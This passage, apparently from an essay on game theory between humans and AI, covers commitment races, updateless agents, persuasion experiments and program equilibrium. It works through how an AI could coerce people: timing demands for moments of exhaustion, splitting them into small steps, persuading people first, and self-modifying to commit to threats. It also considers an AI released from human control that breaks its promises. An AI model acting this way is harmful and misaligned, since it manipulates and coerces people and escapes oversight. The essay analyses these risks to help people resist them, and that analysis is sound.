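Solopova and colleagues asked the models to make decisions in the crisis, not to forecast the students' choices, and a model may be able to predict choices it would not make itself. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of an AI that predicts people by imagining itself in their place. In *AI Arms and Influence*, none of the models made even a symbolic concession when they were losing. A model that expected humans to be equally stubborn would put pressure on them too rarely.

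That study also shows that pressure can change models more than it seems to change people in the laboratory. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level was 175 when it played without a deadline and 900 when it played with one. A person dealing with such a system may find that it too behaves differently in a crisis.

### Choosing the person, the moment and the words

An AI can choose when to make its demand, so a person's average resolve may not protect them. Suppose the AI gains 4 if the person gives in and loses 16 if they refuse. The person refuses 40 per cent of the time on average, but only 10 per cent of the time when exhausted. The AI would lose 4 on average if it pressed on a random day, but gain 2 on average if it waited until the person was exhausted.

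The AI can also try to change people's minds first, and large experiments suggest that talking with an AI has a modest effect on opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive set-up moved people's agreement with a statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, although the models had far less information about each person than an AI with years of their messages would have.

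People's views of politicians seem harder to shift. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports that a model arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was around 10 points.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people taking a quiz for money chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. They gave the persuader's answer about 68 per cent of the time when the persuader was a language model and 60 per cent when it was a human paid to succeed.

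The participants in these experiments had not vowed to resist persuasion, and an opinion about a tax is easier to give up than a vow. The experiments also used older models. But even a small effect could matter for people near the 20 per cent line. If an AI can lower everyone's chance of refusing by 5 percentage points, it can profitably press people whose chance was between 20 and 25 per cent, though it still gains nothing by pressing those who would have refused half the time.

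### Demands too small to refuse

A person who has vowed to refuse a large demand may not think the vow covers a small one. Schelling's example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and the parents never find a good moment to object.

The demand game shows why this works. Suppose the AI asks for 1 four times, instead of 4 at once, and still causes the full damage if she refuses. By refusing, she would now lose 16 to avoid losing 1, so the penalty for giving in must be more than 15, rather than 12, to keep her firm. Someone whose pride is worth 13 to her would refuse the single large demand but give in to all four small ones.

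The AI takes a greater risk this way. It gains only 1 from each demand and still loses 16 if she refuses, so pressing her is worthwhile only if her chance of refusing is below about 6 per cent. A poor predictor could seldom be that sure, but a good one could find the largest amount she will hand over without refusing.

Giving way once may also make people more likely to give way again. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, asked Californian housewives to let a team of men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. Of the women who had received no earlier request, 22 per cent agreed, compared with 53 per cent of those first asked to answer a few questions by telephone. Later researchers have usually found smaller effects, and none of the women in the original experiment had resolved beforehand to say no.

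### Clear rules and shared decisions

Schelling thought simple limits were easier to hold than graduated ones. In war, both sides understand "no gas", but with "some gas" they can argue about how much and where. A personal rule such as "I pay nothing to anyone who threatens me" has the same advantage. It covers demands for 1 as well as 4, and it leaves less room for the way Holton's dieter thinks about a single slice of cake.

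The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The plain promises on "Golden Balls" may have come from contestants who meant to keep them. The war games are discouraging. A rule against any use of nuclear weapons is about as clear as a rule can be, yet players hardly ever mentioned the danger of setting a precedent. They mostly held back because they expected using the weapons to go badly, and an opponent can change that expectation.

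Sharing a decision helps if everybody has to agree before the group can give in. Suppose three people each have a 10 per cent chance of standing firm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will hold out is 27 per cent, which is enough to deter an AI that knows only the odds. With two people it is 19 per cent, which is just too low to deter it. Sharing the decision protects people less if the AI can foresee what each member will do, because the AI can still press the 73 per cent of three-person groups in which everyone will yield.

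If any one member can give in for the whole group, sharing the decision weakens the commitment. Ten people who are each 90 per cent likely to stand firm will all do so only 35 per cent of the time. In the other 65 per cent of cases, an AI that can tell who will yield needs to speak only to that person.

Real groups also talk, so their members' decisions are not independent. *Are Groups More Rational Than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews experiments comparing the two and finds that groups usually come closer than individuals to the self-interested choice that game theory predicts. Once the AI has applied pressure, the self-interested choice is to yield, so a group might talk its angriest member out of the refusal that would have protected them all.

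## Can the AI commit first, or refuse to be moved by human commitments?

A resolute person deters an AI only if the AI responds to its forecast in whatever way serves it best at that moment. If the AI pressed everyone regardless of its forecast, being resolute would only make things worse. The table shows the demand game as a choice between lasting dispositions and lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Human is disposed to yield | Human is resolute |
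|---|---|---|
| **AI presses only those it expects to yield** | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| **AI presses everyone** | 4, −4 | −16, −16 |

A policy of pressing everyone benefits the AI only if it makes more than 80 per cent of those who would otherwise be resolute give up their resolve, because the AI gains 4 from each person who gives it up and loses 16 on each person who doesn't.

The AI would lose less with a narrower policy. It could stand firm only against people who became rigid in order to make it give way, and not press those who are stubborn for other reasons. If it had a person's old messages, it might be able to tell which kind she is, for example by noticing that she first vowed to refuse after reading about how to deter AIs. But the AI has to settle this policy before it studies her, because once it has foreseen that she will stand firm, it can only lose by pressing her.

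### Choosing a policy before looking

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain how an AI might come to hold such a policy. In their example, a researcher who can predict the AI perfectly has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the virus is released, the AI can stop it only by paying $100 million. The researcher will release it only if sure that the AI will pay. An AI that decides after the release will pay, because it would rather lose $100 million than at least $150 million. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus, but would not release it if the AI were going to refuse.

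Soares and Fallenstein favour updateless agents, which stick to the policy that looked best at the outset, like the traveller who pays in Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. On tails, they give you $1,000 only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. After heads, you gain nothing by paying. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

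An updateless AI would be hard to threaten, but it wouldn't necessarily ignore a human's refusals. It would first have to estimate how many people would stop refusing if it ignored them, and how much it would lose when the rest refused anyway.

In a harder version of the blackmail case, the researcher already has a copy of the AI's original code when the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself. An AI that considers only what its actions cause won't make itself refuse blackmail, since that can't change the copy. Soares and Fallenstein would prefer it to reason that the copy thinks as it does, so if it decides to make itself refuse, the researcher will have foreseen this from the copy. Someone is in a similar position if she decides to become resolute after an AI has collected years of her messages. If the AI has stopped collecting them, her new resolve protects her only if the old messages gave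 signs that she would acquire it.

### Commitment races

If both sides gain by settling their policies before learning about the other's, both have a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes where this can lead when agents choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would leave them worse off, even if someone created the situation to exploit them.

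Reputation usually limits this, because even an agent of this kind won't give in to a threat if that would invite more threats. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little, whoever commits first can largely control what the other does.

For Kokotajlo, which commitment comes "first" depends on what the agents know when they choose, not on clock time. Agents learn about each other while making their own choices, and these agents adapt to any commitments they know about by the time they choose. An agent may give way today to a commitment it expects the other side to make tomorrow, yet be unaffected by one made last year that it hasn't heard of. Thinking hard about an opponent can therefore weaken an agent's position, which tempts it to commit before it has thought much.

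This is dangerous if both sides do it. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

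These standards can differ a lot. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 computers, and the first can use all of them but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 67 and the second 33, because each gets two thirds of what it could use. If the first insists on 67 and the second on 50, their demands total 117 computers and can't both be met.

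Kokotajlo's argument is informal, and he says he isn't certain that this is a big problem. He expects AIs to be more prone to it than people, since an AI may be able to make a drastic commitment just by altering its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks the reader to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything.

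### Has the human already moved?

An AI can settle a policy much faster than a person can change her character. But this speed helps only if the AI settles its policy before it learns what people are like, which is difficult for a system trained on human writing. By the time it can reason about bargaining, it has read about many people who refused to give in out of pride, loyalty or spite. Their stubbornness wasn't a response to any AI, and no policy the AI adopts now could have prevented it. In Kokotajlo's sense, these people have already moved, and an AI that cares only about consequences will adapt to them.

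If someone becomes resolute today because she has read that AIs give way to resolute people, she has a weaker claim to have moved first. Her decision depends on what she expects the AI to do, so the AI could have influenced it by being known to press people like her.

But the AI then has to make its policy known and believed. This is harder for the AI than for the human, because it can predict her and she can't predict it. If it announces that it presses everyone, she may reasonably suspect a bluff, since an AI that really acts on its forecasts would gain by saying the same thing. The policy won't change the behavior of anyone who hasn't heard of it or doesn't believe it, and in the demand game the AI loses 16 on each of those who stay resolute. Her inability to predict the AI therefore gives her some protection, but only if the AI takes it into account when choosing its policy; otherwise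 they both lose 16.

### The weaker reasoner's advantage

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game from Vladimir Slepnev in which a human benefits from the AI's greater ability to predict. A human and an updateless AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The AI can simulate the human completely. The human knows very little about the AI, but has heard that it is a powerful predictor. She concludes that if she writes 9, the AI will foresee this and write 1, so she writes 9 and the AI writes 1. She wouldn't do better by writing 10, because the AI would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

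This is a form of the "agent simulates predictor" problem, named after a version of Newcomb's problem. In that version, an agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, so it can work out whether the closed box contains the million. Since its choice can't change what it has worked out, it takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can tell by general reasoning that an agent like this will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent with less computing power might have taken only the closed box and gotten the million. In Slepnev's game, the AI plays the powerful agent, and the human does the general reasoning.

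This and the paradox of omniscience both depend on the better predictor making its best reply. A reader of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that the AI should therefore rewrite itself to always write 9. People who know about the rewrite will write 1, and the AI will get 9 from each of them. People who don't know will still write 9, and neither side will get anything. The AI would have received 1 from each person by giving way, so it gains from the rewrite if more than one in nine people switch from 9 to 1.

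In the demand game, by contrast, the AI needs to change more than four in five, because it loses 16 in a clash, whereas in Slepnev's game it gives up a dollar. Human resolve is therefore much better protection when a clash would do the AI serious damage.

### Two drivers who won't swerve

Suppose a human and an AI play Chicken. The human has resolved to go straight because she expects the AI to predict this and swerve. The AI has resolved never to swerve for anyone who committed to going straight in order to make it swerve. It correctly predicts that she will go straight, so it goes straight too, and they crash.

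Each may have had good reason to adopt its policy. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppose a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability s. Committing to go straight is worth 4s + (1 − s), or 1 + 3s, and swerving is worth 3s + 2(1 − s), or 2 + s. Committing is therefore better whenever s is above one half. If each driver puts the other's chance of swerving at 60 per cent, both commit and each gets 1. If a crash were worth −10 instead of 1, a driver would need to be more than 92 per cent sure that the other would swerve before committing. Worse crashes make early commitments rarer, but two drivers who are confident enough will still make them.

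The AI's skill at prediction doesn't prevent the crash, because the AI has decided not to act on its forecast. A driver who waits to see what the other will do can always avoid a crash, but she gets a payoff of only 2 against anyone who has committed. She also gives other drivers a reason to commit.

### Would capable agents avoid the trap?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races trap only agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent. Suppose two players are dividing $10, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if he refuses, he would agree with a probability slightly below five sixths. The demand then earns the other player slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by making it, however early they commit. Because he still agrees most of the time, a dispute over one dollar usually doesn't leave both players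 with nothing.

In Slepnev's game, an AI following this rule would give way slightly less than five times in nine to a human who writes 9. She would average just under $5 and the AI about 56 cents, compared with the $1 it would get by always giving way. Humans can use the rule too. In the demand game, they would use Schelling's random device with the chance of refusal set just above 20 per cent, so a person would still have to carry out the refusal when it came up.

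Kokotajlo agrees that an agent worthy of the word "rational" would probably handle these situations well, but he is less sure that the first powerful AIs will be such agents. Their developers might give them standard game theory, in which each player makes its best reply, or the AIs might commit themselves while they are still immature. He also sees reason for optimism, because bullying is worthwhile only if most of its targets give in, and people have many learned and inherited defences against exploitation. An AI that expects to meet such people has less reason to commit itself to threatening them.

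Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless decision-making, argues that no rule can determine in advance which information should affect an agent's actions. Using more information helps the agent avoid crashes but makes it easier to manipulate. It has to weigh these effects using its initial beliefs, and agents with different beliefs may choose conflicting policies. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning, since it can respond to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but says the earlier self still had to choose that response without knowing whom it would meet.

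He also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. A more intelligent player finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Bargaining between equally capable AIs may be similar, because as they get better at finding agreements, they also get better at exploiting each other. This argument applies less well to a human and an AI, because their abilities aren't equal and the AI may find human behaviour easier to handle as it grows more capable.

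DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but rejects several arguments for being confident of this. He points out that committing to a fair demand works only if the other side commits to something compatible or adjusts to the commitment, and someone who won't adjust their own demand can hardly count on the other side to adjust. He adds that two agents could agree on the correct decision theory and still bargain differently, because they interpret the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other. If neither lets its demand depend on the other's, they are playing a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves.

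This is a good reply to the claim that capable agents will always avoid the trap. A human facing an AI has somewhat better prospects than two AIs facing each other, because the AI already knows a great deal about people when it settles its policy. But she can't be sure which policy it has chosen. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she faces a real chance of a clash if the AI thinks her refusal is an unfair demand.

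### A solution and its retraction

In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligent AIs don't need to hurry. Each can think for as long as it likes, then commit to a moderate demand, provided it does so before simulating the other. If both demand 49 per cent of a pie, there is no conflict. If both demand 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51, so both end up with 47 per cent.

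A small overlap does little damage under this rule, but the damage grows quickly. If both sides demand d per cent, each gets 200 − 3d per cent. They get 20 per cent each if both demand 60 per cent, and nothing if both demand two thirds. The plan therefore relies on both sides having similar ideas of what is fair.

Within days, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose the other player is a "rock with an ultimatum", which makes a demand and can't withdraw it. Giving way seems sensible if the player became a rock before it could have known that you would give way. You avoid a clash and, since the player knew nothing of your policy, you don't encourage anyone to become a rock. But then a player benefits from becoming a rock without knowing about the benefit, and the race may start again. The author still thought that the plan might keep small overlaps from becoming disasters.

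Someone who has refused demands since childhood is very much like this kind of rock, because she didn't become stubborn to influence an AI. If the AI pressed her, it would lose 16 and wouldn't discourage anyone from imitating her. So even an AI with a strict policy against people who became rigid on purpose should leave her alone.

The exception gives other people a reason to become stubborn and pretend they always were. In the exchange that led to the retraction, a commenter argued that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If too many rocks turn out to be former strategists who have hidden their origins, everyone will grow suspicious and start refusing all rocks. An AI that can tell from a person's messages when she became stubborn has less need to refuse everyone who is stubborn. If it can't tell, some people who have always been stubborn will suffer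 because others imitate them.

### A delay before commitments bind

One proposed remedy, called the boomerang protocol, would give both sides time to withdraw. The parties register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and each commitment stays provisional for a fixed period. Before that period ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, which it reveals afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the party has a reason to keep the decision secret. A party may make its decision depend on another party's only if its own commitment becomes final later than the other's.

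Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. A driver gets 10 for going straight while the other swerves, −20 for swerving and −100 for a crash. Alice commits to going straight one second into the race, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob committed later, so he can submit the decision "I withdraw if Alice doesn't". Alice keeps her commitment, and Bob swerves. A further rule lets Bob offer to stop his car, announce that Alice is braver and pay her 1 if she stops too. She then gets 11 and he gets −1, so both do better.

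The protocol works only if the parties can't easily make binding commitments elsewhere, which the proposal's author considers the hardest part. Between a human and an AI, the rules would also favour the AI, because they favour whoever registers first and that would nearly always be the AI. The human might want to draw lots for priority instead. Sealing the human's decision also doesn't hide it from an AI that can predict it. If the AI foresees that the human will withdraw, it can safely keep its own commitment, while the human can only guess what the AI will do.

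The delay would still give her time to notice that the commitments clash and to ask for advice. But she can suspend only the commitments she has registered, not her temper or her pride. If the AI presses her, she may refuse out of anger even after she has formally withdrawn her commitment to refuse.

### Changing how the conflict is fought

Another remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement, is meant to limit the damage when the two sides make incompatible demands. It is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, and the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on it in 2026. The idea is attractive because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. They make the same demands as before and agree only on what happens if those demands clash.

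In one of the agenda's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. The first demands a half share. The second demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. Both could keep these demands but add that, if they fail to agree, each will try to seize control without using the device. Their conflict would remain, but it would be less destructive.

In the demand game, for example, the human and the AI might agree to limit the damage to 6 each, instead of 16, if the human refuses. The table shows the average payoffs to both sides for a human with a 15 per cent chance of refusing and for one with a 30 per cent chance.

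| Chance of refusing | Damage from a refusal | Damage the AI assumes when deciding | Does it press? | AI's average | Human's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16 | 16 | Yes | 1.0 | −5.8 |
| 15% | 6 | 16 | Yes | 2.5 | −4.3 |
| 30% | 16 | 16 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 6 | 16 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 6 | 6 | Yes | 1.0 | −4.6 |

If the AI keeps deciding as though it would lose 16 from a refusal, the deal helps both sides in the 15 per cent case and harms nobody in the 30 per cent case. If it instead bases its decisions on the lower damage, it presses a person it would otherwise have left alone, and the deal makes her worse off.

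The human also has to keep her side of the deal. Once she loses only 6 by refusing, refusing is 2 worse for her than yielding, rather than 12 worse, so she will probably refuse more often. If her chance of refusing rises from 15 to 50 per cent, the AI stops pressing her and averages 0, instead of the 1 it would average without the deal. The AI would foresee this and reject the deal. She therefore has to respond to a fairly mild danger as though it were a terrible one, which few people could do on purpose.

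The agenda's other main example is a surrogate goal. An agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about some new, otherwise unimportant thing than about what the agent values. A blackmailer then does better to threaten the unimportant thing, and if he carries out the threat, the agent loses nothing it originally cared about. For example, a company might build its AI to value a worthless digital token slightly more than customers' data, so that blackmailers threaten the token instead.

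A person can't simply decide to care about a token. She might instead resolve to pay a blackmailer as readily to save the token as to save her data. But once he threatens the token, she has no reason to pay, much as the person in Kavka's puzzle has no reason to drink the toxin. An AI blackmailer would foresee that she won't pay and threaten her data instead.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but that they or their developers could accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center also warns in its agenda that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. If so, it may already be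 too late for a person who has been a stubborn bargainer for decades to adopt one.

Even if both sides want such a deal, each has to know that the other isn't bargaining harder because of it. The agenda treats this condition as important, but it is hard to check because it depends on what the other side would have done without the deal. An AI that predicts people well could estimate how often a woman would have refused if refusing still meant losing 16, but she has no comparable way to find out whether the AI would have left her alone.

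## Can conditional commitments work when only one side can be read?

A flat vow commits a person to one action whatever the AI does. This suits refusing a demand but works poorly for reaching a deal. If she vows to cooperate regardless, the AI has no reason to cooperate in return, and if she vows never to cooperate, there is no deal. A better commitment would be "I will cooperate if I can verify that you will." Researchers have shown that such commitments can work between computer programs that read each other's code, but between a human and an AI, only the AI can read the other side.

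### Programs that read each other

The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bill and Rose each own a cap in the colour the other prefers. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other, and each would most like to have both. The payoffs below come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), with the AI's payoff first.

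| | Human cooperates | Human defects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **AI defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 0, although both would get 2 by cooperating.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that plays for them and can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to change. This is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium between programs that can act on each other's code. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can sustain a wide range of outcomes in any game, provided each player gets at least as much as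 they could secure if everyone else tried to minimize their payoff.

Programs that cooperate only when their code matches are fragile, because an extra space in one makes both defect. Working out what the other program does is harder than comparing text. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any design received each other's code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

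### How two provers avoid an endless regress

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches through every text of up to k characters for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it then cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

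When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate, provided k is large enough. This result is less obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 per cent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect.

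The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns statements that a proof would make true. If a system can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true", it can also prove the statement. "Both programs cooperate" is a statement of this kind, since finding a proof of it makes both programs cooperate. The argument has four steps:

1. Construct a sentence, S, that amounts to "If there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate." Logic provides a standard way to write sentences that refer to themselves like this.
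2. Suppose there is a proof of S. Then S is true and has a proof, so it follows that both programs cooperate. Adding these lines to the proof of S gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs are searching for exactly that proof. They find it and cooperate. So if there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate.
4. But that is what S asserts, so the first three steps have proved S. Since S now has a proof, both programs cooperate.

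Neither program has to work through an endless chain of predictions about the other's predictions. The proof only has to fit within k characters. Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof length. If k were ten, no useful proof would fit, and DUPOC would defect against every opponent.

CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", sounds kinder than DUPOC. But by the same reasoning, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, because a proof that they will defect would make them defect. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues showed that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which gives DUPOC 3 and CUPOD −1.

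Another program comes closer to the ordinary promise "I will if you will". It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would be matched. By Löb's theorem, two of these programs also cooperate with each other, rather than waiting for each other forever. The programs needn't be completely reliable. If each looks for proof that the other will cooperate with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and then cooperates 90 per cent of the time, both cooperate at least 80 per cent of the time.

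Conditional commitments can also work without proofs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on a program by Caspar Oesterheld that usually simulates the other program and copies what it does, but with a small probability cooperates without running a simulation. When two such programs interact, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates without simulating further and the rest copy it. If the probability is 5 per cent at each level, this takes 20 levels on average.

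### Taking away the symmetry

A person has no code for an AI to prove theorems about, so the AI has only its statistical model of her. She has even less to go on, because a modern AI's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like a program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) draw this contrast between readable code and opaque weights in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, and they also show that language models can misread code. They gave models 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, written as short programs, and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and the models did worse on strategies that used chance.

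The rules that work for programs are of little use to a human who can't prove anything about the AI. If she cooperates only when she can prove the AI will cooperate, she will always defect. If she defects only when she can prove it will defect, she will always cooperate, and the AI can defect and get 3 while she gets −1.

If she knew that the AI followed the rule "cooperate if I predict that she will", she would cooperate and get 2 rather than 0, so only the AI would need to make a conditional commitment. But she can't see which rule it follows. If she were going to cooperate, the AI could get 3 by defecting, and this wouldn't change what she does. She can work this out, so she defects.

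Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. A player has "undetectable deviations" if they can always switch to a different action without the other side observing any difference. In any equilibrium where nobody randomises, such a player must be making their best reply to what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply is always to defect, so the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Randomising doesn't help, because defecting raises the AI's payoff by 1 in every case. Unlike Capraro and Halpern's translucent players, who expect others to notice a change of mind, the AI can switch actions undetected.

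But some useful outcomes survive, because in them the AI is already making its best reply. The table includes two of the earlier games.

| Outcome | Both can read | Only the AI can read | Neither can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperate | Yes | No | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both defect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commitment Game: human plays R, AI plays U | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demand game: AI holds back from a resolute human | Yes | Yes | Only if the AI believes the vow |

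In the Commitment Game, the human acts against her interest, but the AI doesn't have to. In the demand game, the AI holds back because it would lose by pressing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the AI would have to give something up. So when only the AI can read the other side, the human can make credible commitments to the AI, but the AI can't make them to her. This is also why the readable player in Kovařík and colleagues' simulation games can gain from being simulated.

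### Who goes first

So far both players have moved without seeing the other's choice. Suppose instead that the AI has to move first, and the human promises to cooperate if it cooperates and to defect if it defects. Even if she can't read the AI's intentions, she may be able to see what it has done and so check whether her condition has been met.

The AI now has to judge whether she will keep her promise, which it is good at. If it puts the chance at r, it expects 2r − (1 − r), or 3r − 1, from cooperating. If it defects, she defects too and it gets 0, so it should cooperate if r is above one third. Once it has cooperated, she could get 3 instead of 2 by breaking her promise, so she is in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching town. If she is the kind of person who keeps her promises, both sides get 2, and she never needs to understand the AI.

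If the human moves first, the AI can take what she gives it and defect. Its ability to predict her doesn't help her, because she needs to predict it. Many proposed deals with advanced AI have this order. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms discusses a plan in which humans read an AI's mind, confirm that it will honour a deal, and set it free, after which it gives them a good future. Harms objects that the plan is brittle and needs a level of mind-reading that humans don't have and may never have. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, adds that humans would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, so it would have no practical reason to keep it.

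Splitting a deal into stages can help if the AI delivers something at each stage before the human does. Neither side then risks much at any one time. But some concessions can't be split, such as releasing an AI that humans can't recapture. After that, they have nothing left to withhold.

### How much would the human have to read?

She wouldn't need a proof. Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to partial transparency, where each program receives only a belief about which program it is facing. A cautious version of DUPOC cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to opponents that it can prove would cooperate with it. Unlike the original, this version can be exploited, because the actual opponent may be one for which it has no such proof.

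In a test of eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, signals removed varying amounts of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. Full cooperation appeared abruptly. When programs needed to be 80 per cent confident before cooperating, and the signals described how opponents behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signals removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 48 per cent. When programs needed to be only 50 per cent confident, removing 14 per cent was enough. When they needed to be certain, the signals had to remove all the uncertainty.

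Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. All of these reached full cooperation once the signals were good enough, and none did before. (The exact thresholds assume one answer to an open question about the length of proofs. With the other answer, high transparency still sustains cooperation, but there is no single cut-off.)

These experiments always gave both sides the same amount of information, so they don't show what happens when the AI knows nearly everything and the human very little. We can get a rough idea by giving her an imperfect test. Suppose an AI that foresees her choice is either a reciprocator, which cooperates whenever she will, or a cheat, which always defects. Her test identifies each correctly with probability p, and she cooperates only with an AI that passes. A reciprocator passes with probability p and then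 gets 2, so it averages 2p. A cheat passes with probability 1 − p and then gets 3, so it averages 3(1 − p). A reciprocator therefore does better on average if the test is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

The test has to be more accurate than that if reciprocators are rare. She gains by cooperating only if the chance that she is facing a reciprocator is above one third. If only one AI in ten is a reciprocator, passing the test raises the chance above one third only if the test is right at least 82 per cent of the time.

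So even a fairly crude test might be enough to deter cheating, but only if the AI can't tell it apart from the real situation. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if a player only observes how a program behaves on test inputs, the program can behave differently on all other inputs undetected. An offer of freedom or a large share of the world's resources would be hard to imitate convincingly, so she would probably need evidence from inside the AI as well.

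She would also need to know that whatever she inspects controls what the AI does. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this an obstacle even for programs, since a player could share one piece of code and run another. Even a correct reading would help her little if the AI could later rewrite itself or hand its side of the bargain to a successor.

She might not have to understand most of the AI's workings, though. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that two agents can sustain the same cooperative outcomes as under full transparency if each sees only a single number measuring how similar they are. Perhaps humans could also rely on one well-chosen measurement of an AI, but it has to track how the AI would treat them. An AI trained on human writing may sound much like a person without deciding as a person would.

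### Becoming readable by choice

A human can make it easier for an AI to predict that she will keep a promise by writing down exactly what she will do and under what conditions. Glass tested such descriptions in a game between players whose strategies are short documents in plain English. In each round, one player decides whether to split a sum of money with the other or keep it all, and a language model works out the decision by reading both documents. The most successful of nine strategies was to split the money with anyone who would split it in return. Always splitting it and always keeping it came last. Two other language models agreed with the first on at least 96 per cent of the decisions.

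Being easy to understand was important in this game. A player gains about five times as much when someone shares with them as they lose by sharing, so a cooperative player misses out on a lot when others misread them. DUPOC likewise cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can verify, so it defects against programs that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled to check. A person whose promises are full of vague exceptions may have the same problem, even if she means to keep them.

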